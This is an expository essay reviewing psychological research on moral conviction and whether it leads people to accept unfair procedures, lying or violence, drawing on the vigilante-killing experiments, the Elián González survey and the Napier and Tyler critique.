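# Moral conviction and the acceptance of illegitimate means

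## What a moral conviction is and how it is measured

A moral conviction is a person's belief that their attitude on some issue reflects their core beliefs about right and wrong. Psychologists have studied these convictions for about twenty-five years, mostly on political issues such as abortion and the death penalty. People with a moral conviction about an issue vote and volunteer more than others do, and they resist group pressure better. They also seem more willing to accept unfair procedures, lies and even violence for an outcome they think is right. There is now concern that the same is true of people who regard building advanced artificial intelligence as a moral wrong or a threat to everyone alive, though nobody appears to have tested this on them directly.

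Two people, Anna and Ben, may both want marijuana to be legal and feel equally strongly about it. Anna enjoys the drug and would like to buy it without fear of arrest. Ben has never tried it, but thinks it wrong to jail people for what they do to their own bodies. Both would tell a pollster that they strongly favour legalisation, consider the issue very important and are quite certain of their view. Psychologists who study moral conviction would still expect them to behave differently, and Novak and Skitka (2025), in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, use marijuana to explain why. Anna will probably stay friends with someone who wants the drug banned. Ben thinks his view is as plainly true as two plus two making four, and he will find an opponent harder to put up with. If the legislature holds open hearings and then votes the bill down, Ben is more likely than Anna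 to conclude that something is wrong with the legislature. He is also more likely to tolerate a fellow campaigner exaggerating the figures.

### The domain theory of attitudes

The theory behind these predictions comes largely from Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, and her collaborators. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) calls it the domain theory of attitudes and sorts attitudes into three domains by how a person experiences them.

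A preference is a matter of taste, and people readily tolerate tastes that differ from their own. A convention is a rule that one's group or its authorities follow. Americans think driving on the left is wrong in the United States but acceptable in Britain, because it is wrong only where it breaks a local rule of coordination. Someone who holds a moral imperative thinks that violating it is wrong in every country, whatever the law there permits. Children already distinguish moral rules from conventional ones at about age three.

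The domain an attitude belongs to depends on the person who holds it and very little on the issue. Political scientists have often assumed that it depends on the issue. Skitka and colleagues criticize a study of the 2004 American presidential election for counting abortion and gay marriage as moral issues and the Iraq war and the economy as nonmoral ones without asking voters how they saw them. Thirty-one percent of Americans say that abortion is not a moral issue. Attitudes also move between domains over time, as attitudes to smoking have since the 1960s, and researchers call the move into the moral domain moralization.

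According to the theory, moral convictions have several features that strong preferences and conventions lack. One is that people see their moral convictions as objective facts that are true for everybody. Skitka and colleagues report a pooled analysis of 21 issues from three studies, with more than 4,600 observations, in which participants rated how moral each of their positions was, how objectively true, and how universally it applied. Moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with perceived objectivity and at 0.44 with perceived universality. At 0.50, about two thirds of people with above-average moral conviction will also be above average in seeing their view as objective fact, compared with half if the two were unrelated. At 0.44, the share is slightly lower. These correlations are large for social psychology, but the same people answered both sets of questions, which tends to raise such figures.

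Seeing morals as objective may also involve more than one belief. Zijlstra (2019), in *Folk moral objectivism and its measurement*, found that believing that moral truths hold independently of what anyone thinks is separate from believing that they hold for everyone. People who believed in universal truths were more punitive toward those who break norms, while people who believed in independent truths were less so. If this holds up, a person's belief that their morals are objective is a poor guide to how harshly they will treat opponents.

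The next feature is independence from authorities and peers. According to Skitka and colleagues, the sense of right and wrong of people with moral convictions does not depend on authorities, though these people are not rebels by temperament and will happily back an authority that decides as they think it should. It also depends little on the group. In an experiment that Novak and Skitka describe, students first reported their views on torturing terrorism suspects and how moral those views were. At least a day later, each joined a computer discussion in which all the supposed fellow students took a different position from theirs, and the participant always answered last. The stronger a student's moral conviction beforehand, the less the student gave way. Novak and Skitka's own studies suggest a reason. They asked a total of 984 people (Americans, plus Indians in the last study) whether particular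 attitudes expressed who they were as individuals or which groups they belonged to. Across six issues, only how much an attitude expressed the individual self predicted moral conviction.

Moral convictions also feel like obligations. Scott Morgan, a co-author of the 2021 review, studied people involved in a graduate assistants' strike, a faculty union drive and a dispute over compulsory testing to find out why those with stronger convictions were more willing to act. A sense of obligation explained the link in all three disputes, and anticipated pride helped explain it in one. The link was not explained by expecting to make a difference, wanting to advance their group or fearing they would regret staying out. This matters for the acceptance of illegitimate means because a person who acts out of duty has less reason to stop when the action looks unlikely to work.

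People are less willing to compromise on issues they see in moral terms. Ryan's *No Compromise* (2017) found in three studies that Americans with moralized attitudes opposed compromises, turned against politicians who made them, and gave up material gains. In one test, people could receive a few dollars only if a group campaigning against their view on Social Security, the public pension system, also got money. Those with stronger moral convictions were somewhat more likely to refuse. Pensions are largely an economic issue, so the effect is not limited to issues like abortion or the death penalty. In *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations* (2020), Delton, DeScioli and Ryan had participants bargain over political policies for real payoffs in three experiments, and moral conviction was again associated with more aggressive strategies. Refusing to bargain breaks no rule, but it leaves people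 with fewer legitimate ways to settle a dispute.

### The questions researchers ask

To measure moral conviction, researchers name an issue and ask people how much their view of it is a matter of morality. In 2005, Skitka and two colleagues used the basic item, asking people how much their feelings about the issue were connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions". Later studies added a second item, on whether those feelings are "based on fundamental questions of right and wrong", and some added a third, on whether they rest on moral principles. People answer each item on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much". A separate group of researchers has used a nine-point scale and asked people whether their position is a moral stance, is morally correct, and rests on strong personal principles.

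The method assumes that people can tell whether an attitude of theirs is moral, and that morality comes in degrees. The evidence for degrees is reasonably good. How moral a person rates an attitude predicts how much distance they keep from people who disagree, even after accounting for whether they class it as moral at all. Skitka and colleagues concede that people are often bad at explaining why a view is moral to them, and claim only that people recognize that it is, so respondents never have to give reasons when they answer the items.

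Asking people directly whether they hold a view as a moral conviction is probably wise, because the reasons they give can mislead an observer. *The Problem with Morality* (Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments in which listeners thought speakers moralized an issue less when they argued from consequences than when they argued from absolute values. An activist who talks about probabilities and death tolls may therefore hold an intense moral conviction without sounding as if they do.

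People who are asked about their moral convictions can tell what the questions measure, so anyone who wants to look principled can choose the highest rating. A score of five therefore shows only what people report about themselves.

### Strong opinions that are not moral

The main rival explanation for nearly every finding in this field is attitude strength, which covers how extreme, important and certain an attitude is. On this view, moral conviction is just strong feeling. People who care a lot about an issue will naturally be stubborn about it, and will call it moral if a psychologist suggests the word.

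Some researchers have in effect accepted the objection by using importance as a stand-in for moral conviction. Skitka and colleagues reject this for two reasons. First, the concepts differ. A man whose house shakes all night from passing lorries may be certain that he wants a bypass built, and care about it more than anything else on the ballot, without thinking his neighbours wicked for opposing it. Second, in the 2005 studies, measures of attitude strength sometimes related to other variables in the opposite direction from moral conviction, so a researcher who used importance as a proxy could get the direction of an effect wrong as well as its size. For the same reason, the reviewers left out studies that average a person's moral convictions over many issues or label an issue moral without asking the participants.

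Researchers usually separate attitude strength from moral conviction statistically. They ask how extreme, important and certain the attitude is, ask the moral items as well, and enter all the answers into one regression. In effect, they compare people like Anna and Ben, whose attitudes are equally strong but differ in moral conviction, and see whether a difference in behaviour remains. Researchers in this field call an attitude that is both strong and moral, like Ben's, a moral mandate.

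*Interpersonal Consequences of Moral Judgments about Others* (Bauman and Helzer, 2023) describes an experiment from the 2005 work, which Bauman co-authored. At the start of the semester, students reported their views on abortion in class and completed several measures of attitude strength. Each later came to a laboratory expecting to get acquainted with another student, and was told as "inside information" that this student was strongly pro-choice. The other student was not in the room, but a jacket and a book bag lay on one chair. The experimenter asked the participant to take a chair from a stack by the wall and sit down while he went to look for the student. When he came back, he measured the distance between the two chairs. With attitude strength held constant, pro-life students sat farther away the stronger their moral conviction was, and pro-choice students sat closer. Other researchers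 have since found the same pattern with a pro-life partner and with other issues.

The chair study is persuasive partly because its outcome, where people put a chair, is observed behavior rather than a questionnaire answer. Statistical controls depend on good measures, however, and if three or four survey items measure strength of feeling imperfectly, some of its effect can be mistaken for an effect of moral conviction. The effect of moral conviction survives in study after study, with different issues and different controls, so unmeasured strength is unlikely to explain all of it. Experiments that make an attitude more moral without making it stronger would give a clearer answer, and researchers have tried some.

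### What counts as loosening

The troubling claim about moral conviction concerns the acceptance of illegitimate means, which are ways of reaching a goal that break laws, fair procedures or widely shared moral rules. Moral conviction differs from two related and better-known ideas in psychology. In moral disengagement, people suspend their own standards in order to do what they would otherwise condemn, whereas people with a moral conviction act because of their standards. In moral licensing, people feel that their past good deeds have earned them a lapse. People with a moral conviction instead justify an act by its goal, regardless of what they did before.

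Loosening can take several forms, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. The mildest is indifference to fair procedure. In one study that Skitka and colleagues review, a group decided how to divide a donation to a charity whose aims either fitted or offended each participant's view of abortion, and the experimenters gave only some participants a say. All the participants could see that having a say was fairer. Yet among those with strong moral convictions about abortion, only the charity's aims affected how fair they thought the decision was. Skitka and a colleague had earlier found much the same in a study of a killing by vigilantes.

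Distrust of authorities goes further, in that a person who dislikes a ruling comes to doubt the legitimacy of the court that made it, meaning its right to decide and to expect obedience. Tolerance of lying means accepting it when an advocate for one's own side deceives the public. Rule-breaking in laboratory studies has been as minor as walking off with a pen. Support for violence is the most serious form, and the reason people worry about moral conviction.

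Studies of all these forms also differ in whether they observed judgments, stated intentions or behavior. It is easy to judge an act acceptable, especially when someone else did it, whether in the past or in a made-up story. Saying that one would do it oneself is a slightly bigger commitment. When the act is violent, the literature calls this a radical intention, meaning a stated willingness to use violence for a cause. Neither response means that a person will act. Many people who excuse a lie would not tell it, and most people who agree with a statement about fighting for their cause will never use violence.

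Reviewers sometimes overlook these gaps. Skitka and colleagues write that people are "tolerant of nearly any means, including lying and violence" when these bring about morally preferred ends. "Tolerant" is accurate, since most of the evidence consists of judgments, with some intentions. The only observed rule-breaking they report is the theft of the pen. Novak and Skitka go further and write that moral convictions can motivate violent protest and terrorism. That may be true, but going from excusing violence on a questionnaire to committing it requires an inference. Kovacheff and colleagues are more cautious about terrorism, and say only that researchers have postulated the link.

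### Absolute ends and absolute constraints

People who fear moral zeal often speak of moral absolutes, which can be either ends or constraints. An absolute end is a goal that a person believes outweighs every other consideration, such as preventing human extinction by any means. An absolute constraint is a rule that a person believes must never be broken, whatever the goal, such as a refusal of all violence. Someone with an absolute end has a reason to lie or sabotage if nothing else will work, while someone with an absolute constraint against such acts has a reason not to, even then.

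Psychologists have studied constraints mostly under the name of protected or sacred values. To find out whether someone holds such a value, researchers ask whether an act should be forbidden no matter how great the benefits. People who hold protected values often refuse even to weigh them. In an experiment that Kovacheff and colleagues recount, participants read about a man called Robert who had to choose between spending $100,000 to save one child's life and spending it on hospital improvements that could help many people. Robert chose the child. Participants wanted to punish him anyway, because he had been willing to think about it. (The experimenters took it for granted that a child's life was sacred to their participants and never measured it, as Kovacheff and colleagues point out.)

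When the question is illegitimate means, the difference between protected values and moral mandates goes beyond research method. Kovacheff and colleagues treat the two as much the same thing and say that method is the biggest difference between the two lines of research. They define morality, as most laypeople understand it, in terms of acts that are right or wrong regardless of outcome. On that definition, moral people ought to be the most scrupulous about means, yet the same paper reports that moral values can lead people to justify any means to a moral end. Both statements can be true, because absolute rules differ in what they require. "The guilty must be punished" requires a result, whatever must be sacrificed for it, and that can include a fair trial. "Never punish anyone without a fair trial" is just as rigid, but it protects the trial.

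The standard questionnaire cannot distinguish people who would accept any means to a moral end from people who would rule some out. Suppose two campaigners against animal experiments both believe the animals must be freed. One would do whatever it takes, while the other would never threaten or hurt a person. Both will answer "very much" when asked how far their feelings about animal experiments are connected to their core moral beliefs. Only a separate question about what each would refuse to do could show which of them might send a threatening letter to a scientist.

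## A defendant killed by a vigilante or by the state

*When Due Process Is of No Consequence* (Skitka and Houston, 2001) reports one of the earliest experiments on moral conviction and illegitimate means. Skitka and Houston wanted to find out why people sometimes reject the result of a fair procedure, so they invented a murder suspect named Smith, who is either lawfully executed or killed by a victim's father. Earlier research had mostly found that people will generally accept an outcome they dislike if the procedure behind it was fair, which psychologists call the fair process effect. Yet riots followed the acquittal of the police officers accused of beating Rodney King, and reactions to O. J. Simpson's two trials varied widely depending on whether people thought he was guilty.

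Skitka and Houston proposed that people who feel morally certain of the right verdict judge a trial by whether it reaches that verdict. Procedure should matter only to people without that certainty. They also expected people to think worse of a procedure after it had produced a result they thought was wrong, much as people find more fault with a scientific study's methods when its findings contradict their beliefs.

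Skitka and Houston began by asking 61 undergraduates what justice requires of a criminal trial. On a nine-point scale of agreement, the students averaged above 7 for each of several statements to the effect that courts must convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. They averaged 5.08 for a statement that they could tolerate some guilty people going free for lack of proof. Skitka and Houston concluded that ordinary people hold moral mandates about verdicts. The answers are weak evidence for that conclusion, since hardly anyone would deny that a trial ought to reach the right verdict, and the students gave up nothing by agreeing.

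### An honest or a lying detective

In the first experiment, 136 undergraduates read a newspaper report about the murder of a young married couple during a burglary. An informer's tip led a detective to suspect Smith, who was on parole for burglary and was a cousin of one of the victims. The detective got a warrant and found items in Smith's apartment that might have come from the crime. Smith then stood trial for the murders.

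Skitka and Houston wrote twelve versions of the report by varying three things, one of which was whether Smith was guilty. Some students read that he had bragged to friends about the killings, and others that a friend of his had bragged about committing them. In both cases, the police didn't know about the bragging. The rest read only that people familiar with the investigation were deeply divided about his guilt.

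The versions also differed in how the detective got the warrant. The honest detective told the magistrate that he had never dealt with this informer before. The magistrate granted the warrant anyway, but the trial judge later ruled that this was a mistake and excluded the evidence. The dishonest detective told the magistrate that the informer had a long record of reliability, and the judge, unaware of the lie, let the jury see the evidence from the search. Finally, the versions differed in whether the jury convicted or acquitted Smith.

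Students rated the fairness of the outcome from −4 to +4. When they knew whether Smith was guilty, they thought it fair to convict him if he was and acquit him if he wasn't. Whether the verdict matched his guilt accounted for 41 percent of the variation in their ratings, and the detective's lie had no detectable effect. When Smith's guilt was unclear, the verdict made no difference, but students rated the outcome at 1.04 after an honest investigation and −0.41 after a dishonest one. That difference accounted for 8 percent of the variation and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

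The students had noticed the lie, since they rated the fairness of the legal process at an average of −1.29 when the detective lied and 0.29 when he did not. But the verdict also affected their ratings. When Smith was guilty, the average was 1.06 if the jury convicted him and −0.09 if it acquitted him. When he was innocent, it was 1.66 for an acquittal and −2.21 for a conviction. When his guilt was unclear, it was −0.21 whatever the verdict.

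Skitka and Houston report an average of −0.21 for each of the two groups who read about the unclear case, but 0.79 for the two groups combined. This is arithmetically impossible, so at least one of the published averages must be wrong. The direction of these results is probably more reliable than their size.

### A shooting outside the courthouse

A lie about an informer is a fairly small abuse compared with the conviction of an innocent man, and Skitka and Houston worried that it had been too small for participants to notice. In the second experiment they replaced it with a killing. Another 123 undergraduates read about the same crime and the same honest investigation, and believed that the case was real. Smith died in every version. In half of the versions, the state executed him after a jury found him guilty in a fair trial. In the other half, the murdered husband's father shot Smith dead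 as police officers were leading him into the courthouse on the first day of the trial. The father collapsed, sobbing about avenging his son and his son's wife, and the police easily took him into custody.

Smith was again clearly guilty, clearly innocent or neither, which made six groups of about 20 students each. The students rated three statements: that the outcome of the case was fair, that justice was served because Smith got the outcome he deserved, and that he deserved what happened to him. Skitka and Houston averaged the answers into one score. They report numerical averages only for the unclear case, so the table gives just the direction of the ratings for the other two.

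| What readers knew about Smith | Executed after a fair trial | Shot before the trial | Variation due to the manner of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | Fair | Fair | 3% (not significant) |
| Innocent | Unfair | Unfair | Under 1% (not significant) |
| Guilt unclear | 0.35 | −1.29 | 10% (significant) |

Students who knew whether Smith had committed the murders judged the fairness of his death by his guilt or innocence. It made no significant difference to them whether the state or a grieving father had killed him. Students who did not know thought his death slightly fair after a trial and unfair without one.

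Skitka and Houston describe the guilty man's death as "equally fair" whether the state executed him or a vigilante shot him, but a nonsignificant result from such small groups cannot establish that. If the groups were equal in size, the published test statistics imply that the fairness ratings for these two deaths differed by about one point. The difference was 1.64 points when guilt was unclear. With 20 people in each group, a one-point gap could easily arise by chance, but it could also be real.

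Students rated the trial as a fairer *procedure* than the shooting overall, and the difference was not detectably smaller among those who knew the truth. Even students sure of Smith's guilt seem to have considered the trial fairer. This went against their prediction that students who knew the truth would rate the two procedures as equally fair and only the uncertain students would prefer the trial.

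Students rated the trial 0.30 and the shooting −0.23, a strikingly small difference. Smith's guilt mattered more. Averaged over both ways of dying, students rated the procedure 1.44 if he was guilty, 0.32 if his guilt was unclear, and −0.59 if he was innocent.

### Moral conviction or mere knowledge

The experiments manipulated what students knew about Smith. Skitka and Houston assumed that this knowledge would produce a moral conviction, so that anyone who learned Smith was guilty would feel morally bound to see him punished. They checked this in the vigilante experiment by asking whether "true justice" required that Smith be punished or set free. They did not ask the standard questions about moral conviction, which came into use later. In their 2021 review, Skitka and colleagues still describe the students who knew the truth as having strong moral convictions about it.

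The answers to the check fit the theory only in part. Students who knew that Smith was guilty agreed firmly that justice required his punishment (3.19, again on a scale from −4 to +4). Those who knew he was innocent agreed only weakly that justice required his release (1.19) and barely disagreed that it required his punishment (−0.50). Students in the unclear case were supposed to have no mandate, but they held more definite views, agreeing that justice required punishment (1.56) and disagreeing that it required release (−1.77). If the strength of a mandate decides whether procedure matters, the manner of death should have mattered more when Smith was innocent than when his guilt was unclear, but it mattered less. Perhaps the death of an innocent man seems so unfair that a trial makes little difference.

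The whole pattern also has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve moral conviction. A fair trial is a way of finding out who committed the crime. People who don't know whether Smith is guilty can treat a jury's verdict as evidence, but a shooting gives them none. Those who already know don't need that evidence. Telling students that Smith was guilty gave them knowledge and, presumably, a moral conviction too, so the experiments cannot separate their effects.

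To tell them apart, researchers need to study disputes in which there is no hidden fact for a court to uncover, and to measure how strongly each person sees the issue as a moral one. Skitka's next study did both.

### The value protection model

Researchers had so far proposed two motives for caring about fairness. Skitka, Bauman and Mullen (2016) recount in *Morality and Justice* that researchers first assumed people want a fair share of material rewards, and from the early 1980s argued that people value fair procedures because fair treatment shows them that their group respects them. Neither motive obviously explains why someone would be outraged by a verdict when they have no stake in the case and the authorities have not mistreated them.

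Skitka (2002), in *Do the Means Always Justify the Ends*, proposed a third motive, which she called value protection. People want to see themselves as good, partly by taking a stand on a few chosen issues. Someone who cares about the sanctity of life may express this by opposing abortion and feel no need to oppose the death penalty as well. The stand becomes part of who the person is. When a court or an electorate threatens it, the person defends it by calling the decision unfair, finding fault with how it was made and refusing to accept it. When no such stand is threatened, people use the fairness of the procedure as a guide to the fairness of the result.

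Skitka tested the model on abortion, civil rights and immigration. She measured how strongly people held moral mandates on these issues and how fair they thought the procedures of political institutions were, both when the institutions posed no obvious threat to their position and when the Supreme Court or a state referendum might go against it. Without a threat, the strength of people's mandates was unrelated to how fair they thought the institutions were. Under threat, the strength of their mandates, but not their earlier opinion of the institution's fairness, predicted how fair they thought the procedure and outcome were, whether they accepted the decision, and other signs of moral outrage.

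A moral conviction about abortion affects how a person sees a court only when the court might rule against that conviction. Committed campaigners could therefore give ordinary answers to a survey about whether they respect the law in general, even if they would reject the first ruling against their cause.

This study also answers some of the objections to the Smith experiments. Skitka asked about real issues and real institutions rather than an invented murder, and she measured the strength of each person's mandate instead of presuming it. A Supreme Court decision on abortion does not reveal a concealed fact in the way that a murder trial might, so it is harder to argue that her participants ignored procedure because they already knew the answer. (They may have felt that they knew it, but that is close to what having a moral conviction means.)

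But her study is correlational, and attitude strength may explain some of the result. In 2001 Skitka and Houston conceded that the role of attitude strength was still an open question. They had only preliminary data from the 2000 presidential election, in which moral conviction about a candidate predicted reactions to proposals for settling the disputed count, even among people who felt equally strongly about who should win. The chair experiment and the other 2005 studies came later.

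Skitka, Bauman and Mullen conclude in *Morality and justice* (2008) that authorities gain or lose legitimacy depending on whether they deliver the morally correct outcome, and that emotion plays an important part. Anger at the wrong outcome seems to explain much of why people with moral convictions stop judging decisions by the procedure. Researchers disagree about how completely these people stop. The psychologists Napier and Tyler have challenged the analyses behind the claim that they do, and Skitka and Mullen defend those analyses in *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns* (2008).

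### A fair death and a justified killing

None of this shows that the students approved of what Smith's killer did, because all three statements about the outcome were about Smith and what he deserved. A student could think that a double murderer deserved what happened to him and also that the father belonged in prison, as many people feel when one gangster kills another.

In every version of the story, the father fires the same shots for the same reason. The police did not know who had been bragging about the murders, and presumably he did not either. Yet students thought the death fair when Smith was guilty and unfair when he was innocent, so they cannot have been rating the father's decision, which was equally reckless each time. To learn what students thought of the father, Skitka and Houston would have had to ask how angry the shooting made them, how much they sympathized with him and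 what sentence he should get.

The two questions about procedure come closer, because they were about whether the process that decided Smith's fate was fair. But someone can call a process fair after the fact without saying that the father was right to act or that others should do the same. Skitka and Houston go too far when they write that moral mandates "appear to legitimize any procedure so long as the mandated end is achieved". They are more careful about the step from accepting vigilantism by others to justifying one's own, and only ask how large it is. The 2021 review's remark about tolerating nearly any means rests partly on this experiment, but the students tolerated a death that someone else had already caused and that they read about in a newspaper story.

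Nobody appears to have repeated the vigilante experiment, either in its original form or with a proper measure of moral conviction. The nearest later work, *Anger and support for retribution in Mexico's drug war* (García-Ponce, Young and Zeitzoff, 2021), tested anger as the explanation instead of conviction. It surveyed 1,200 people in western Mexico, where organized crime is widespread and vigilantes operate. People who had been exposed to violence were angrier and more supportive of harsh punishment, including vigilante action. The survey measured support for the means itself, among people who may have to live with the consequences. But these respondents also had reasons to want retribution that students reading about Smith did not.

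Pauls, Shuman and Halperin studied value protection more directly, in three American studies of whether a perceived moral violation makes people willing to join ordinary or more radical collective action. The closest parallel for actual conduct is a laboratory experiment in which participants could break a rule of fair procedure themselves, instead of excusing someone else for breaking it. In *Misconduct in the prosecution of severe crimes*, undergraduates prosecuted an invented case of either murder or assault, with the two cases otherwise identical. Those with the murder case more often withheld evidence that would have helped the defense, and they believed more strongly that the suspect was guilty. They may have felt that a murderer must not escape, or they may have felt more pressure to win a serious case. The second explanation is part of the theory the experiment was designed to test.

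## The seizure of Elián González and the dispute over fair procedure

Students who read about an invented murder have no stake in it and know only what the experimenter tells them. In the spring of 2000, Skitka and her colleague Elizabeth Mullen were able to study a real dispute while it was still going on. It concerned Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy whose mother had died the previous November when their boat sank on the way to Florida.

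Relatives in Miami had taken Elián in and wanted him to stay in the United States, while his father wanted to take him home to Cuba. The immigration service and a federal court sided with the father, but the relatives did not hand the boy over. Lawyers for the two sides were still negotiating by telephone when federal agents raided the house just before five in the morning on Saturday, April 22. *Reno's Raiders*, a hostile account in the magazine WORLD, reports that eight agents went in. A news photograph, described in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Elián Freed*, shows an agent in a helmet and body armor reaching for the frightened boy with one arm and holding an assault rifle in the other. Elián was back with his father the same day, and within hours protesters in Miami's Little Havana were carrying poster-sized copies of the photograph with the words "Federal child abuse". He returned to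 Cuba in June.

In this case, what should happen to the boy was easy to separate from how the government went about it. Someone could want Elián back with his father and still be appalled that armed agents had seized him before dawn, or want him to stay in Miami and still admit that officials had gone through the courts and tried to negotiate. Skitka and Mullen suspected that people who saw the matter as one of right and wrong would have trouble separating the two.

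### Opinions before and after the raid

Skitka and Mullen (2002), in *Understanding Judgments of Fairness in a Real-World Political Context*, surveyed Americans before the raid, after it, and again after the case had ended and Elián was in Cuba. The sample was random and nationwide, as Mullen and Nadler note in *Moral spillovers*. Skitka and Mullen measured how strong a moral mandate people held about the boy's future and how fair they thought the authorities' procedures were. They then examined which of the two better predicted people's judgments of the outcome.

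The survey is valuable because it includes answers from before the raid. People who dislike a decision tend to find fault with how it was made, so researchers who ask only afterwards cannot tell whether people's views of the procedure shaped their views of the outcome or the reverse. Opinions given in the weeks before the raid could not have been reactions to it. If the fair process effect held here, people who had thought the authorities were acting fairly should have found the outcome easier to accept, even if they had hoped for a different one.

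Skitka and Mullen found that moral mandates predicted judgments of the outcome's fairness much better than earlier views of the procedure did. People who felt morally bound to see the boy reunited with his father tended to think the outcome fair, and people who felt morally bound to keep him out of Cuba tended to think it unfair. The value protection model predicts this for people whose moral position is under threat.

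But the raid was itself a new part of the procedure. A person might reasonably have thought in March that the government was handling the case well, then changed their mind when they saw the photograph. Their earlier opinion would then predict their later one poorly because the government's conduct had changed, not because they had stopped caring how the government acted. Some of the apparent effect of moral mandates may also have come from strength of feeling alone, as in Skitka's other study from 2002.

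It is also doubtful that people who approved of the raid were accepting illegitimate means. The government said it had run out of alternatives and was enforcing decisions of the immigration service and a federal court (*Raid Hits Raw Nerve*, National Catholic Register). Gallup (2000) telephoned 613 adults on the afternoon of the raid, and a majority backed the removal. Many of them presumably thought the agents were doing their job. The survey is therefore better evidence about people who reject a lawful decision because they think it immoral than about people who excuse lawbreaking for a good cause.

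### Why a wrong outcome makes the procedure look unfair

Psychologists have proposed three explanations for why people with moral mandates think less of a procedure after it goes against them. The first is motivated reasoning. A woman who is certain that Elián belonged in Miami may be so unwilling to accept the result that she looks for flaws in the procedure, asking why the agents did not wait for the lawyers to finish or whether they needed rifles. The second is that she may identify with the Miami relatives because they share her view, and want her own side to win, much as a football fan does when judging a referee. The third is that the outcome makes her angry, and her anger affects how she sees everything connected with it, so she can feel that the procedure was unfair without finding a flaw in it.

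All three explanations predict the same low ratings, so to tell them apart researchers have to measure the proposed link between the outcome and the ratings, whether that is the search for flaws, identification with one party, or anger. If anger is the link, people with moral mandates should be angrier when the outcome offends them, and the angriest should give the lowest ratings. The effect of the outcome on the ratings should also shrink when researchers compare people who are equally angry. The other two explanations have to pass the same test with their own measures.

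In *Exploring the psychological underpinnings of the moral mandate effect* (2006), Mullen and Skitka tested the three explanations against each other in two studies, and the results supported the anger explanation. People with moral mandates became angry when an outcome went against their moral position, and their anger lowered their opinion of both the outcome and the procedure.

If this is right, explaining the procedure better to people who have lost may not do much good. An official could answer every complaint about a warrant without reducing the anger, because the complaints did not cause it. But this conclusion is tentative, since people also get angry because they think a procedure was unfair. An experimenter can assign people to read about one outcome or another, but their anger is their own response, so it is hard to be sure whether it came before or after their judgment of the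 procedure. A better test would raise or lower people's anger by some unrelated means and see whether their view of the procedure changed too.

Anger at a bad outcome also explains only half of what worries people about moral conviction. It can explain why someone condemns a fair procedure after losing, but not so easily why someone overlooks an unfair one after winning, because a person who got the right result has no reason to be angry about it. The students who thought it fair that a vigilante had killed the guilty Smith were in that position. They may have been angry at Smith for the murders, but Mullen and Skitka's explanation concerns anger at the decision.

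### A say in a donation

Researchers could not vary the procedure in the Elián case the way they can in an experiment. In experiments, they have most often studied the effect of giving people a say before a decision, which psychologists call voice. People who have had a say usually think the decision is fairer, even when it goes against them. Platow, Huo and colleagues describe the benefits as so robust that researchers may be tempted to assume everyone always wants a say.

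*Moral Disagreement and Procedural Justice* (Bauman and Skitka, 2009) tested whether having a say in a decision still has this effect when the decision touches a moral conviction. The experiment concerned a donation to a charity that fitted or offended people's views on abortion. It avoids the main weakness of the Elián survey because the experimenters controlled the procedure, so no surprise like the raid could make an earlier opinion of the procedure out of date.

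Having a say made the process seem fairer to participants with strong moral convictions, but it did not make the outcome seem fairer. Normally, people who have been heard are more inclined to think that the decision was right, or at least one they can live with. Moral conviction seems to remove this effect while leaving people's sense of what a fair process looks like more or less intact. Similarly, the students who read about Smith rated a trial as a fairer procedure than a shooting even when they were sure of his guilt.

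This is compatible with the anger finding. An angry person may give a low rating to every procedure that produces what they see as the wrong result, and still rate one that let them speak slightly higher. But anger did not override everything else, since having a say still improved some people's ratings of the process.

Some participants may not have wanted a say, which is another possible reason why having one did so little to change their views of the outcome. Platow, Huo and colleagues point out that researchers have usually given people a say without asking whether they want one, and they cite Bauman and Skitka's work as evidence that people value it to different degrees. Someone who thinks abortion is murder may not want to help decide about a donation to an abortion-rights group, since taking part might feel like complicity. Giving such a person a say would be a poor test of whether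 fairness matters to them. However, the participants who had a say did think the process was fairer, which would be odd if they had resented being asked.

The unfair procedure was also mild, since being left out of a decision about a donation is a slight and hardly an abuse of power. Bauman and Skitka showed that treating people fairly does not win them over to an outcome they find immoral. It would take a different experiment to show that the same people would treat their opponents unfairly, or accept someone else doing so, to get the outcome they wanted.

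### Napier and Tyler's objection

Courts, police forces and legislatures regularly make decisions that some people hate. Tom Tyler, a psychologist who has studied fair procedure for decades, is the best-known advocate of the view that they can keep people's cooperation by making those decisions fairly. The law professors Bowers and Robinson summarize the claim for criminal justice: people who think the system's procedures are fair are more likely to obey the law, cooperate with the authorities and defer even to outcomes they dislike. They contrast this with separate research on the benefits of punishing people in ways that match the public's sense of justice. A court can usually hope both to follow fair procedures and to satisfy the public's sense of justice, but not when a fair trial leads to a verdict that much of the public finds immoral. If Skitka and her colleagues are right, moral conviction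 would make fair procedure least useful in these cases, where a court most needs it.

In an earlier study, *Governing amid Diversity*, Tyler used two experiments and a survey to compare how much people's views of the legitimacy of Congress depend on the fairness of its lawmaking and on their agreement with its decisions. However, he treated agreement as a sign of self-interest. Someone who opposes a tax because it will cost them money may well accept it after a fair vote, and one would expect fair procedure to have the most effect in such cases. A fair vote will not necessarily reconcile people to a law they think is wicked. Skitka's model is about moral objections of this kind, so evidence about self-interest cannot refute it.

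In *Does Moral Conviction Really Override Concerns About Procedural Justice?* (2008), Jaime Napier and Tyler therefore re-examined the data that Skitka and Mullen had relied on for the model. At that point, the main evidence from real political disputes was the Elián survey and Skitka's study of abortion, civil rights and immigration. Napier and Tyler argued that procedure still matters to people with moral convictions, and that Skitka and Mullen had drawn too strong a conclusion from their analyses. Even if Napier and Tyler are right, moral conviction may still have a large effect.

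It is easy to confuse the claim that procedure matters less than a morally right outcome with the claim that procedure does not matter at all. Suppose that, among people with strong moral convictions, getting the right outcome raises the fairness rating of a decision by 5 points. If moral conviction overrides procedure, a fair procedure adds nothing to that rating. If moral conviction only outweighs procedure, a fair procedure might add 1 point. In both cases, these people will rate the right decision made unfairly far above the wrong decision made fairly, so showing that the outcome has the larger effect does not distinguish the two claims. That requires estimating the effect of procedure separately, among people with strong convictions, and testing whether it is zero.

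The same thing can be put as a simple equation:

*F = a + pP + mM*

Here *F* is how fair a person thinks the outcome is, *P* is how fair they think the procedure is, *M* is how well the outcome fits their moral position, and *a* is a constant. The weights that people give to procedure and to morality are *p* and *m*. Moral conviction outweighs procedure if *m* is larger than *p* among people who have the conviction, and overrides it if *p* is zero among them.

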